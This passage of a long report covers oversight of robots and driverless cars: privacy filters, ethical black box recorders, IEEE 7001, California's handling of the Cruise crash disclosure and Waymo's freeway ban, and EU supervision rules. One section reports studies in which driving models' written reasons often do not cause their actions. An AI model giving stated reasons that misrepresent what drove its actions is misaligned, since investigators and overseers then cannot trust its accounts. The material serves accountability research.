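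A stricter approach is to send no ordinary video. *Seeing Less Is Not Seeing Safely* (2026) describes a system that keeps the robot's full perception on board and releases only a reduced representation suited to the task. Even this can leak private information. To have the robot fetch an object, the system must identify it, which reveals what the household owns and what somebody wants to do with it. For example, a request for insulin reveals medical information even without a picture.

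### What households accept

There is little good evidence on what people will tolerate. TechRadar asked its WhatsApp followers how they felt about a robot that learns from data in their home (*Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*).

| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, but a housekeeping robot would be awesome | 409 | 47% |
| Awful, a total breach of privacy | 340 | 39% |
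| What they've always dreamed of | 73 | 8% |
| Happy for NEO to train in their home | 48 | 6% |

The 870 respondents were self-selected from nearly half a million followers, and the most popular option combines doubt about the data with enthusiasm for the robot. Full pre-order books don't prove that buyers will let a remote operator into their homes either, because the $200 deposit is refundable.

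An opinion article in The Robot Report argues that 1X should make remote work the product and sell NEO as a body for remote workers. Buyers would then at least know what they were getting. Many people already let a cleaner into their bedrooms and might accept a remote one on similar terms. However, they have met their current cleaner, and cleaners don't normally film their visits for their employer.

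### When privacy hides a danger

Suppose an operator is using NEO to carry a pot across the kitchen, and a toddler crawls up behind it. If the filter blurs the toddler, the operator can still see that someone is there and stop. If it removes people from the picture, or shows only the pot and the worktop, the operator may make NEO step back onto the child. Blurring can also hide an emergency, because the operator might need to see a person's face to tell whether a figure on the floor is a teenager watching television or a grandparent who has collapsed.

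To avoid a collision, the operator needs to know where people are and how they are moving, but not who they are. A plain silhouette with its distance marked would therefore protect privacy with little loss of safety. It wouldn't help much if a grandparent collapsed. 1X could let the operator lift the filter for a few seconds in such cases, while immediately notifying the owner and logging the event. But the operator must first suspect that something is wrong, and someone must review the log regularly. Uber reviewed the footage of its drivers too rarely.

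If the filter fails to recognise a person, that person loses privacy, though the operator can still see them. The filter can also mistake a hazard such as a hot pan for something private and hide it from the operator. This second error becomes more common if the company sets the filter to hide anything doubtful.

Proposals for stricter supervision would expose more of home life to remote operators. Eide and Holt, whose company Wybe Labs is developing a certification scheme for robots, treat private homes as a separate class, so good results in a care home would not count there. Robots that learn as a fleet could do only supervised work unless their updates passed a check at each site. Even for a care home, their example requires at least 400 supervised hours at the site, with at most one intervention caused by the robot, before the robot earns full standing at a level with less supervision.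 They call these numbers proposals rather than tested limits. NEO's battery lasts four hours, so 400 hours would take 100 full charges, and in a home someone would be watching throughout. A member of the household could do some of the watching and would see nothing they don't already see, but would probably be slower than a trained operator to notice that the robot was about to fail.

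## Recorders for investigators and the ethical black box

Robots in homes will often work with no one watching, so after an accident people may have to reconstruct events from records. The NTSB could describe the last 5.6 seconds before the Tempe crash in detail because Uber's car had logged its classifications and plans. A household robot may not keep such a log, and if it does, its owner may need the manufacturer's help to read it.

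In 2017, Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and Marina Jirotka of the University of Oxford proposed that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. Their "ethical black box" would continuously store time-stamped sensor readings, the robot's internal state, its motor commands and its decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. They chose the name because they think it would be unethical to deploy a robot without one. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* contains the strongest form of the proposal, in which the law would require the recorder.

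The black box receives data from the robot but sends none back, so unlike a runtime monitor, it can't block a command. It helps only with review afterwards.

### The draft standard, field by field

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of an open standard for robots that interact directly with people. The draft defines three types of record. One is a single metadata record that identifies the robot, its manufacturer, a responsible person with contact details, and the recorder itself. The robot's version, serial number and operator are optional. Another is a single "data data" record, an index that gives the number of stored records, the position of the next one, and the dates and times of the oldest and newest.

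All other records contain robot data. Each record starts with its type, size, date and time, and ends with a checksum, a short code computed from the contents and used to detect accidental corruption. When the storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest robot data.

The table lists the remaining robot data fields, with an invented entry from a care robot at 14:32:10, just after its user has fallen.

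| Label | Content | Sample entry |
|---|---|---|
| botT | The robot's own clock, in case it differs from the recorder's | 14:32:08:00 |
| actD, actV | Position demanded of a motor, and its actual position | 001:+0090.00, 001:+0088.50 |
| batL | Battery level | 212 |
| tchS, irSe, lfSe | Touch, infrared and line-following sensors | Infrared 01:004 |
| gyrV, accV, tmpV | Rotation, acceleration and temperature | Temperature 01:+0031 |
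| micI, camF | Sound clip and still picture | One picture of 307,200 bytes |
| txtC, txtR | Command to the robot, and its reply | No command; "I can't reach the home hub. Please help." |
| decC | Code for a decision, with a reason if available | 0031:hub connection lost |
| wifi | Connection and signal strength | 0:00 |
| sysX | Anything the manufacturer adds | 01:no data from room sensors |

These entries would be spread over several records. The draft suggests logging motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, pictures every ten seconds, and commands whenever they occur. A two-second interval may be enough for a slow care robot, but it would have produced only about three records of the Tempe sequence and could have missed Uber's one-second braking delay.

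The sample shows that the robot had lost its connection and was asking for help. It records no fall, but an investigator can't tell whether the fall detector ran and found nothing or wasn't running. The draft has no standard field for the state of a safety function, so the manufacturer would have to add one. It also makes nearly all the robot data optional, including decisions, so a recorder could conform to the draft without logging any decisions.

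### What the log leaves to witnesses

The sample is based on a fictional case in Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), *Robot Accident Investigation*. Rose, an elderly woman, falls in her kitchen, and a neighbour later finds her on the floor. Her robot should have raised the alarm but is moving around the flat, apparently aimlessly.

The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home hub during the previous 24 hours, including when Rose fell. Its camera and navigation sensors were producing faulty data. It had repeatedly asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably didn't understand the problem.

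Witnesses supply details that the log lacks. Rose remembers climbing on a chair to reach a high cupboard. She wasn't wearing her alarm bracelet, and the paramedics' account of her condition suggests that she was too weak to call to a robot more than two metres away. The cleaner mentions wiping the whole robot with disinfectant, which almost certainly damaged its sensors. An engineer with only the log would have seen the faulty data but might never have guessed the cause.

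The investigators combine this evidence using why-because analysis. They list what happened and what should have happened but didn't, and connect each item to its causes. They test each connection by asking whether the effect would have occurred without the cause. In Rose's case, the robot did not cause the fall, but its alarm depended too heavily on the hub, so it couldn't have sent an alert even if it had heard her or seen her fall. The investigators recommend adding a backup mobile connection and having the robot report connection faults to a maintenance engineer instead of to Rose.

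### The mock accidents

The RoboTIPS project, which developed the recorder, then staged accidents with volunteers. In April 2022, five colleagues from the Bristol laboratory acted out the kitchen fall with a Pepper humanoid robot. Only the man playing the victim knew the whole scenario. Two researchers from Oxford examined the scene and the log and interviewed the others. *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022) reports that they correctly identified the robot's role, but it omits the detailed findings so that the team could reuse the scenario.

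In June 2023, a team staged an investigation into why a toy robot dog had started to behave differently and distress a girl who was attached to it. For ethical reasons, the team did not stage the incident itself. The investigators used testimony and a log to identify the cause correctly as a software virus. The team repeated the exercise that July with an expert in accident investigation and another in robot safety, who also reached the correct answer, according to RoboTIPS (2025).

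The fullest account is Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*. In February 2024, a volunteer playing a warehouse worker called Paul wore a powered exoskeleton for lifting loads. Paul argued with his supervisor, Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Paul then ignored advice to take a break and kept working alone until a box fell on his face. Other volunteers played a second supervisor, a manager and a paramedic, and an exoskeleton engineer played the manufacturer's expert.

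The recorder stored 12 values a second. Six came from the muscle sensors and the decisions based on them, and six described the position, torque and temperature of the elbows. At the time of Paul's accident every value dropped to zero, and the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power, as the team had planned. Only the witnesses could tell them that Paul had ignored his manager and hadn't waited for a new supervisor.

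It remained unclear whether Paul had pushed Mike because the witnesses disagreed and the log was incomplete. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested that he hadn't, but a fault had kept the recorder from capturing the muscle signals.

The paper calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of power loss, but it also recommends a regular "heartbeat" entry because zeros could equally mean that the recorder had failed. The zeros do seem ambiguous. The exoskeleton sent its data to a laptop by Bluetooth, so the investigators also needed to rule out a broken link.

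The investigators found the muscle data hard to interpret and asked for software to plot or replay it. They thought they should have examined the log before the interviews so that they could ask better questions. They also warned that a log can be persuasive and misleading, because it records only part of what happened.

These exercises show that investigators can use such a recorder, but not how much it improves their conclusions, because the project doesn't describe a comparison team that worked without the log. The investigators also weren't all outsiders, since Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, had helped write the project's framework for investigating robot accidents.

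### Scoring a robot under IEEE 7001

The engineering body IEEE has developed a broader standard, 7001, for measuring how transparent an autonomous system is. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft, and *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that IEEE later ratified it. The standard covers five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A robot receives a level from 0 to 5 for each group, depending on whether it has the features that the level requires.

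Suppose Rose's robot comes with a printed manual and a recorder that stores every field in the sample record. The table shows how the robot scores against the draft's shortened definitions for robots.

| Level | For the user | Met? | For the accident investigator | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | Yes | A recording of the robot's surroundings that investigators can play back | Yes |
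| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | No | A time-stamped log of sensors, commands and motors | Yes |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | No | A log that follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions | Yes |
| 4 | A "what would you do if…?" function | No | The reasons for those decisions | Yes |
| 5 | Not defined | – | Tools that help to visualise the log | No |

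The robot reaches level 1 for Rose and level 4 for an investigator, if the draft recorder format counts as an open standard. Each investigator level includes the ones below it, but the user levels are separate, so a designer could offer the simulation instead of the manual.

Rose would have benefited most from level 4. If she had asked what the robot would do if she fell while the hub was offline, an accurate answer would have revealed the danger before the accident, whereas the log revealed it only afterwards.

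The standard doesn't combine the five levels into one score. A robot complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a claim of compliance means little by itself. Designers assess the risks to decide which levels they need. In one of the draft's examples, a hospital cleaning robot needs only level 3 for investigators because it has few behaviours and doesn't learn.

### When a neural network gives the reasons

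A robot that follows written rules can log the rule behind each decision, but a vision-language-action model (VLA) has no such rules. Its recorder can store the camera images, the instruction, the resulting movements and the version of the network. Some VLAs also write out their reasoning before they act, and a manufacturer could log this text to reach level 4, although the text may not describe what caused the action.

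Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this on four driving models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They kept the camera images the same, changed the meaning of each model's written reasoning, and measured how far the planned path moved. They then subtracted the effect of rewording the text without changing its meaning, and compared the result with the shift from blanking the cameras.

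For two of the models, AutoVLA and ORION, changing the meaning of the text moved the path by an average of about 3 per cent as much as blanking the cameras did. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler moved the path about 16 per cent as much. These models seem to need some text, but its content matters little. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5 responded more to content, at 14 to 19 per cent. In the strongest case, the end of its path moved by about two metres, which could matter a great deal on a road.

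The team also checked whether each model went left or right when its text said it would. AutoVLA followed its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes on one set of driving data, while Alpamayo-1.5 did so in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. The team judged direction by the side on which the path ended, so a bend in the road may have hidden some small movements. AutoVLA's text thus usually matches its path even though changing the text has little effect, perhaps because the scene determines both. An investigator who found a matching reason in AutoVLA's log could easily mistake it for the cause of the robot's movement.

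Two other recent studies also suggest this. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that driving plans got only slightly worse without the written reasoning but much worse without information about the car's own motion and route. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) found no correlation between how well models answered questions about causes in a scene and how well they planned a suitable path, but they tested only ten driving models, too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

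The evidence from robot arms is mixed. *Fast ECoT* (2025) made an arm's network act before it had finished reasoning and measured how much the movement changed. The movement depended somewhat on later reasoning steps, but it changed little when the network acted with no reasoning at all.

Training may help. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) rewarded a driving model when its description matched the scene and each step of its reasoning was consistent with the next. The model's reasoning became more consistent, and it responded better to unusual changes in the scene. But they note that a model can write perfectly consistent reasons and still choose its action another way.

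Investigators should therefore treat a stated reason as a clue to test. If the log contains the exact inputs, the network version and any random settings, they can run the network again with one thing changed. Manalu and colleagues did something similar when they erased objects from the pictures. The missing object no longer appeared in the models' stated reasons, but the new paths didn't always match the new reasons. When a neural network runs the robot, being able to repeat a decision is probably more useful to investigators than having a written explanation of it.

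Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues warn in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour* that judges may trust a robot's account too readily. They note that British law presumes a computer was working properly, so anyone who disputes its data needs an expert, which can be expensive.

### Objections to the recorder

The objection about storage is the easiest to answer. At the draft's suggested rate, one camera produces 8,640 pictures a day, which take up about 2.7 gigabytes if each is 307,200 bytes, as in the sample record. A 128-gigabyte memory card would hold about seven weeks' worth. Continuous sound would need more space, but Rose's investigators used only 24 hours of data. The greater risk is that a robot left running after an accident overwrites the evidence, so somebody has to secure the log promptly.

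Privacy is harder to protect. A recorder in a home stores pictures and voices. *Embodied AI* (2025) recommends that future standards make black boxes mandatory, but acknowledges that they give data thieves another target. The manufacturer could encrypt the log, keep it on the robot for a few days and open it only after an accident. Even so, a family might reasonably refuse sound recording and accept that some accidents will be harder to explain.

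Manufacturers may also object that a detailed log would reveal trade secrets. A list of sensor readings and movements reveals fairly little about how the software works, but rerunning a decision requires the network. A manufacturer could run the network on its own computers while an independent expert chose the tests and watched.

The most serious objection is that the manufacturer controls the log. The company decides what to record, may be the only one able to read it, and may be defending itself in court. California's dispute with the taxi company Cruise over the records of a 2023 crash shows that this is a practical problem. The draft recorder offers little protection against tampering, because anyone who alters a record can compute a new checksum.

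*AUDITA* (2026) presents a certified record as a successor to the ethical black box. It uses a ledger, a shared record that makes later changes easier to detect. The ledger could protect entries once the robot has written them, but it can't recover a decision the manufacturer chose not to log. To get such decisions logged, an outside body would have to set the required fields and test the recorder before the robot goes on sale.

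### Which robots carry recorders

The ethical black boxes that RoboTIPS describes are research devices. The project built them for the small e-puck and MiRo robots, and used others with Pepper, the toy dog and the exoskeleton. Vehicles are much further ahead. Many cars and lorries carry event data recorders, though a car's recorder may keep as little as 30 seconds of data, and driverless cars keep more detailed logs. According to Winfield and colleagues, many other robots in 2021 lacked even the plain data log that IEEE 7001 requires for level 2.

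IEEE 7001 is voluntary unless a law or contract adopts it. European law requires some AI systems to log events, but this is narrower than Winfield and Jirotka's proposal, which also covers the reasons for a robot's decisions where they are available. The public may favour stricter rules, at least for cars. Salvini and colleagues cite a survey about a girl hit by an empty self-driving car when no witnesses were present. In that survey, 73 per cent of respondents expected a ban on driving software that cannot provide a record of what happened.

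## The regulator as outside reviewer in California from Cruise to Waymo

Driverless cars need permits in California, so the state can take a company's cars off the road if it finds them unsafe. To use that power well, state officials have to know what the cars have done, and in 2023 they depended on the taxi company Cruise to tell them.

At about 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and fled. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned. The taxi hit her and stopped, then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

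The fullest account is a filing by Cruise (2024) to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the two state agencies that regulate driverless taxis. It contains an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, both hired by Cruise.

### How the software misread the collision

The taxi was travelling at 17.6 mph in the next lane when the Nissan hit the woman. Its software had tracked both correctly but had not accounted for a possible collision between them. She landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. According to Exponent, the taxi had to start braking by then to avoid hitting her. It began braking about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

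Cruise's software then mistook a frontal collision for a side impact, which a human driver probably would not have done. The software chose its response to a collision partly by which side of the car had been hit, which it determined from the object's tracked position just before contact. The woman was lying face down, and the lidar sensors used for this detected only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, treated the crash as a less severe side impact, and chose to pull over rather than make an emergency stop.

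The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where this manoeuvre was supposed to end, but its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software did not accept the position. The taxi paused for less than a tenth of a second, set off again and reached 7.7 mph. One of its side cameras showed the woman's lower legs the whole time. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. It stopped the taxi only because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which it interpreted as a fault. Otherwise the taxi might have travelled up to 100 feet further while searching for a place to stop.

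Pulling over is the usual way for a car to reach a minimal risk condition, but it is dangerous when the software doesn't know what the car has hit. Exponent said that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

### What the remote staff saw

The taxi sent a three-second clip with sound to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona at 9:29 pm, according to Luu, who published detailed notes on the investigation. A 14-second clip followed at 9:32 but ended before the dragging. In Cruise's own interviews, one remote operator remembered that "you could see and hear the bumps", and another had seen the taxi already pulling over.

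Remote staff could hardly have prevented the taxi's second movement, because it lasted only about seven seconds. Cruise's accounts differ on whether staff were connected by then. Its chief operating officer wrote that the taxi had moved before the connection, while Cruise later told the state that staff were connected but the taxi had moved on its own.

The remote staff could still have told their managers what they had seen. Cruise did not interview them until 10 October, eight days after the crash. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood that showed how far the taxi had gone, but Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that the photographs reached the company's leaders that night. The first known internal message about the dragging came at 3:45 am, when Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, worked it out from data at the remote assistance centre. More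 than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met its regulators later that morning.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video from nine of the taxi's cameras, let it "speak for itself", and discuss the dragging if someone asked. Wood played the video over the internet from his home computer, and the connection kept failing.

| Who | What they received on 3 October | How they learned of the dragging |
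|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | The video, with connection problems | An adviser reportedly noticed that the taxi moved again, but nobody discussed dragging |
| NHTSA | An interrupted video, then a full copy at 1:40 pm | From the copy |
| Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | A video, but the two sides disagree about which one and how much of it played | From another agency |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video, without interruptions | They saw it and asked, and Cruise confirmed it |
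| CPUC | A telephone call. The two sides disagree about whether Cruise offered the video | Cruise sent the video on 19 October with a text that mentioned pulling over but not dragging |

Wood showed the same video at the meeting with the city departments. A fire official asked whether the taxi had stopped and then moved, and Wood replayed the video as many as six times. Two Cruise employees who had never seen it also noticed the movement at once. The video could therefore show what had happened, but only if it played properly and people watched to the end.

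NHTSA had asked before its meeting whether the taxi or a remote assistant could tell that someone was trapped underneath. Wood said yes. According to some who were present, he added that the last thing anyone would want to do was move with a pedestrian under the car. Nobody from Cruise pointed out that the taxi had done that, although the movement appears in notes from the company's preparatory meeting as the "biggest issue candidly".

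Cruise's written reports were also incomplete. NHTSA requires companies to describe events before, during and after a crash, but Cruise's first two reports left out the dragging. The paralegal who prepared the first one said he had not known about it. The third report, filed on 3 November after pressure from GM, included it. On the morning of 3 October, a Cruise executive emailed the DMV's director a summary of the crash that also left out the dragging. Cruise did not file the DMV's collision form, because it believed the form applied only to cars with a testing permit. This taxi was operating under a deployment permit, which covers commercial service.

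On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing the taxi's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. The DMV said this failure made it harder to judge whether the cars were safe.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show an intention to mislead, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Some employees recalled hearing that colleagues were relieved the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but it did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the firm's clients were Cruise and GM, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's.

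In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over its incomplete crash reports. That November, in an agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. That admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's conclusion. The company had already lost its chief executive, dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

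### Access to the company's data

The full video was ready at 2:14 am on 3 October, more than nine hours before the DMV's meeting. If Cruise had been required to send it to the DMV automatically, Wood's internet connection and the choice of clip would not have mattered. The DMV had to request nine-camera footage on 10 October. Three days later Cruise showed it a nine-minute compilation from six cameras, which left out the low front views that showed the movement most clearly. The DMV insisted on the 45-second version and received it that day.

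Even the full video doesn't show why the taxi moved, because it doesn't reveal that the software mistook the collision for a side impact or that the map contained an error. Exponent found these errors by spending several days at Cruise, where it examined the recorded data frame by frame with the company's software and interviewed its engineers. Exponent had to rely on what Cruise provided and could not guarantee that this was complete. Much of the published analysis is blacked out to protect business information, so outsiders can read the conclusions but can't check many of the steps behind them.

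A regulator would need similar access to reach its own conclusions, and staff who could interpret the data. A standardised recorder would make that easier, but the regulator would still need a right to the recording. At a minimum, it seems reasonable to require companies to hand over the video and logs automatically within hours of any crash that injures someone. Companies would worry about trade secrets, but a regulator can receive data without publishing it.

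### The rules of April 2026

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that give the DMV more information, though not quite this kind of access. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarises them. Companies must report system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, as well as collisions and the miles their vehicles drive. The mileage is needed to compare fleets, because 20 immobilised cars is a much higher rate for a fleet that drives 10,000 miles a week than for one that drives four million.

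The company compiles all of these reports itself, but the police provide a more independent source. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must inform the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer considers the behaviour dangerous and asks for priority, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles*. The company still passes the notice on, but it can't easily leave out an event that an officer has recorded. The DMV can also send a company a "Preliminary Information Notice" requiring information about violations or risky behaviour.

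Two of the rules deal with emergencies. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, because the San Francisco blackout had made slow answers an obvious problem. Local emergency officials can also declare an area off limits by electronic message, which is known as emergency geofencing. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. The limit seems to apply to sending the instruction, since a car stuck in traffic could take much longer to get out.

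Before granting a permit, the DMV now also requires a safety case, a document setting out the evidence that a vehicle is safe. It must cover at least 14 areas, and the department can bring in outside experts to evaluate it, according to the law firm Covington. NHTSA has long invited companies to submit voluntary safety assessments, but it neither approves nor comments on them, and companies have mostly sent general descriptions. Regulators should learn more from California's safety cases, although these also start with evidence the company has selected.

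### What the final rules dropped

The original proposal would have required a special permit for both remote drivers and remote assistants. The final rules require one only for remote drivers. Assistants need an ordinary driving licence, and the rules set training standards for them.

In Austin, an assistant's one-word answer led a Waymo taxi to pass a school bus that was picking up children, which makes the lighter requirement harder to justify on the grounds that assistants only give advice and the car makes the decisions. A permit would presumably have let the DMV bar an individual from the job after a serious mistake. A driving licence is a weak substitute, because the driving test doesn't check whether someone can judge a scene from video.

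I would not make too much of the missing permit, though.

A register of approved assistants would not have shown how often they give wrong answers, and none of the reporting duties listed by the DMV and Covington covers this.

The rules may change. The SELF-DRIVE Act, a bill before Congress when Sidley wrote, would stop states from restricting driverless vehicles whose manufacturers have prepared a safety case.

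### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

The new rules also let the DMV restrict where a company's cars drive, how fast, in what weather and in what numbers. The department can therefore limit one kind of driving without shutting down the rest of a service, as it did with Waymo in 2026.

On 18 May several Waymo taxis drove into active construction zones on freeways. The DMV imposed a restriction, and Waymo paused freeway rides across the country. In June the company recalled more than 3,800 cars (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had driven past signs marking ramps as closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo began gradually bringing back freeway rides in late July.

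The problem returned in the autumn, when Waymo's taxis had eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to recall documents cited by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. On 9 November, three more taxis entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo taxi on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to get past a traffic break, in which police cars hold back all the lanes behind them. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents and that its cars hit nothing.

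On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on the state's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*). The restriction covers both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. The rides had been available in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). The company still tests on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel, and its taxis still use ordinary streets.

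Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo announced two recalls on 20 November. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had corrected before it filed the recall. The other concerns the closed freeway lanes. Waymo's remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways, and Rivers reported on 30 November that the company was still working on a permanent one.

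### Who noticed the pattern first

Before the DMV acted, Waymo's records already contained eight incidents in 37 days from a fault that the company had tried to fix. It is unclear whether anyone at Waymo had connected them by 6 November, or when the DMV learned of them. Either Waymo had made the connection and kept its taxis on the freeways anyway, or its monitoring had missed the return of a known problem.

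The DMV moved quickly after the Burlingame and traffic-break incidents. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that another driver filmed the taxi at the traffic break and that the video spread widely online. The public heard about the restriction only on 17 November, six days after it took effect.

The new reports might not have revealed the pattern sooner. A taxi that drives smoothly into a closed lane has not stopped, braked hard or hit anything, and its software may register no failure. Covington says that companies must also report breaches of traffic law, which should include driving into a closed lane, but the company first has to recognise the breach. Remote assistance has the same weakness, because a car that doesn't detect a closure won't request help with it. Road workers and police officers at the site can see the mistake immediately,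 so their reports may be the best early warning, and a direct line from road crews to the DMV would cost little.

### Whether a good average answers a specific hazard

Waymo says its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It also reports 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*).

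These figures are a good reason to let Waymo's taxis operate, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the cars are safe around freeway construction. They end in June, before the autumn incidents, and they count only crashes, so they leave out cases where a taxi passes close to a road worker without hitting anyone.

Even a serious crash might barely change the average. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over a certain distance and Waymo's cars have five, or 95 per cent fewer. If a Waymo taxi then enters a closed lane and seriously injures a worker, the total rises to six, and Waymo could still report 94 per cent fewer serious crashes. That figure would not show that people who work on freeways at night face a danger most other road users do not.

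Stopping freeway service until Waymo has a better remedy seems justified. A narrower restriction could keep the cars away from planned closures, but that would not help with a police traffic break, and the corrections made after May had already failed once. The best argument against the ban is that some passengers will now make the same trips with human drivers, who may crash more often. If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on freeways, a narrower restriction might prevent more injuries, but the figures Nusca gives don't separate freeways from streets.

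The restriction will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that it has fixed the problem. Because the first fix failed, the department should ask for more than the company's own test results. It could have outside experts choose the closures and police signals for a test, without telling Waymo in advance, and watch how the cars respond.

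## European rules for those who supervise machines

California's DMV can take driverless cars off the road after they behave unsafely. The European Union also regulates how makers design machines, and some of its rules concern the person who will supervise them. Most of these rules are in the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). It applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, which was based on the assumption that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement. That assumption fits a forklift truck better than a robot that navigates a warehouse by itself.

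The regulation covers warehouse robots, but Article 2 excludes cars and aircraft, so other laws apply to driverless taxis and delivery drones. It also excludes household appliances covered by the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, a category that may or may not include a humanoid such as NEO.

### What the supervisor sees and may order

Annex III contains the design requirements. Section 3.1.1 defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. The person responsible for supervising the machine does so through a "supervisory function", which is remote, "non permanent" surveillance using a device that receives information and alerts from the machine and sends it a limited set of orders. The supervisor therefore doesn't have to watch the machine continuously.

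Section 3.2.4 requires that the supervisor have a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing and where it is. The machine must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or imminent, that need intervention. The supervisor can only order the machine to stop, start, or move to a safe position and state. These orders must work only while the machine's protective devices are working and the supervisor can see its movement and working area, either directly or through something like a camera.

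Annex III doesn't explain why the list is so short, but other requirements suggest a reason. Under section 3.3, the machine must perform its safety functions by itself even while carrying out a remote order. Somebody who guides a machine by remote control counts as a "driver" rather than a supervisor, and remote-controlled machines need extra protections, such as stopping automatically when the driver loses control or an expected signal fails to arrive (section 3.3.3). A supervisor responding to an alert may have a poor picture and little idea of what led up to it, but can't do much harm with only three orders available.

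The Coco operator in Chicago took a delivery robot through a bus shelter. A supervisor limited to the orders in section 3.2.4 couldn't have done that, because choosing a path isn't one of them. The supervisor also couldn't shrink a robot's safe zone to get it through a narrow gap, as the operator of the German parcel van could. With such cautious limits, somebody will have to walk over to a stuck robot more often.

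The wording is unclear on two points. Read literally, the visibility condition also applies to stopping, so a supervisor whose camera had failed couldn't stop the machine. The legislators presumably didn't intend this. The machine also must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive, but it is unclear whether the function is active when the equipment is connected and nobody is at the desk. If it counts as inactive whenever the network drops, one failed router could stop every robot in a building. The Commission is preparing a non-binding guide that may settle these questions. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the guide's notes on autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished in October 2026.

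Section 1.1.6 also tells designers to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which Uber demanded of its safety drivers. The section says the machine should, where relevant, communicate to operators what it is going to do and why.

### What the machine must record

Section 1.2.1 requires two kinds of record. The first covers the safety-related decisions of software that performs a safety function, and must be kept for one year after the data is collected. The second covers the versions of safety software uploaded to the machine and data about any "intervention", and must be kept for five years after the upload. Section 1.1.9 uses "intervention" to mean changes to the machine's software or hardware, so a supervisor's order to start or stop probably doesn't count.

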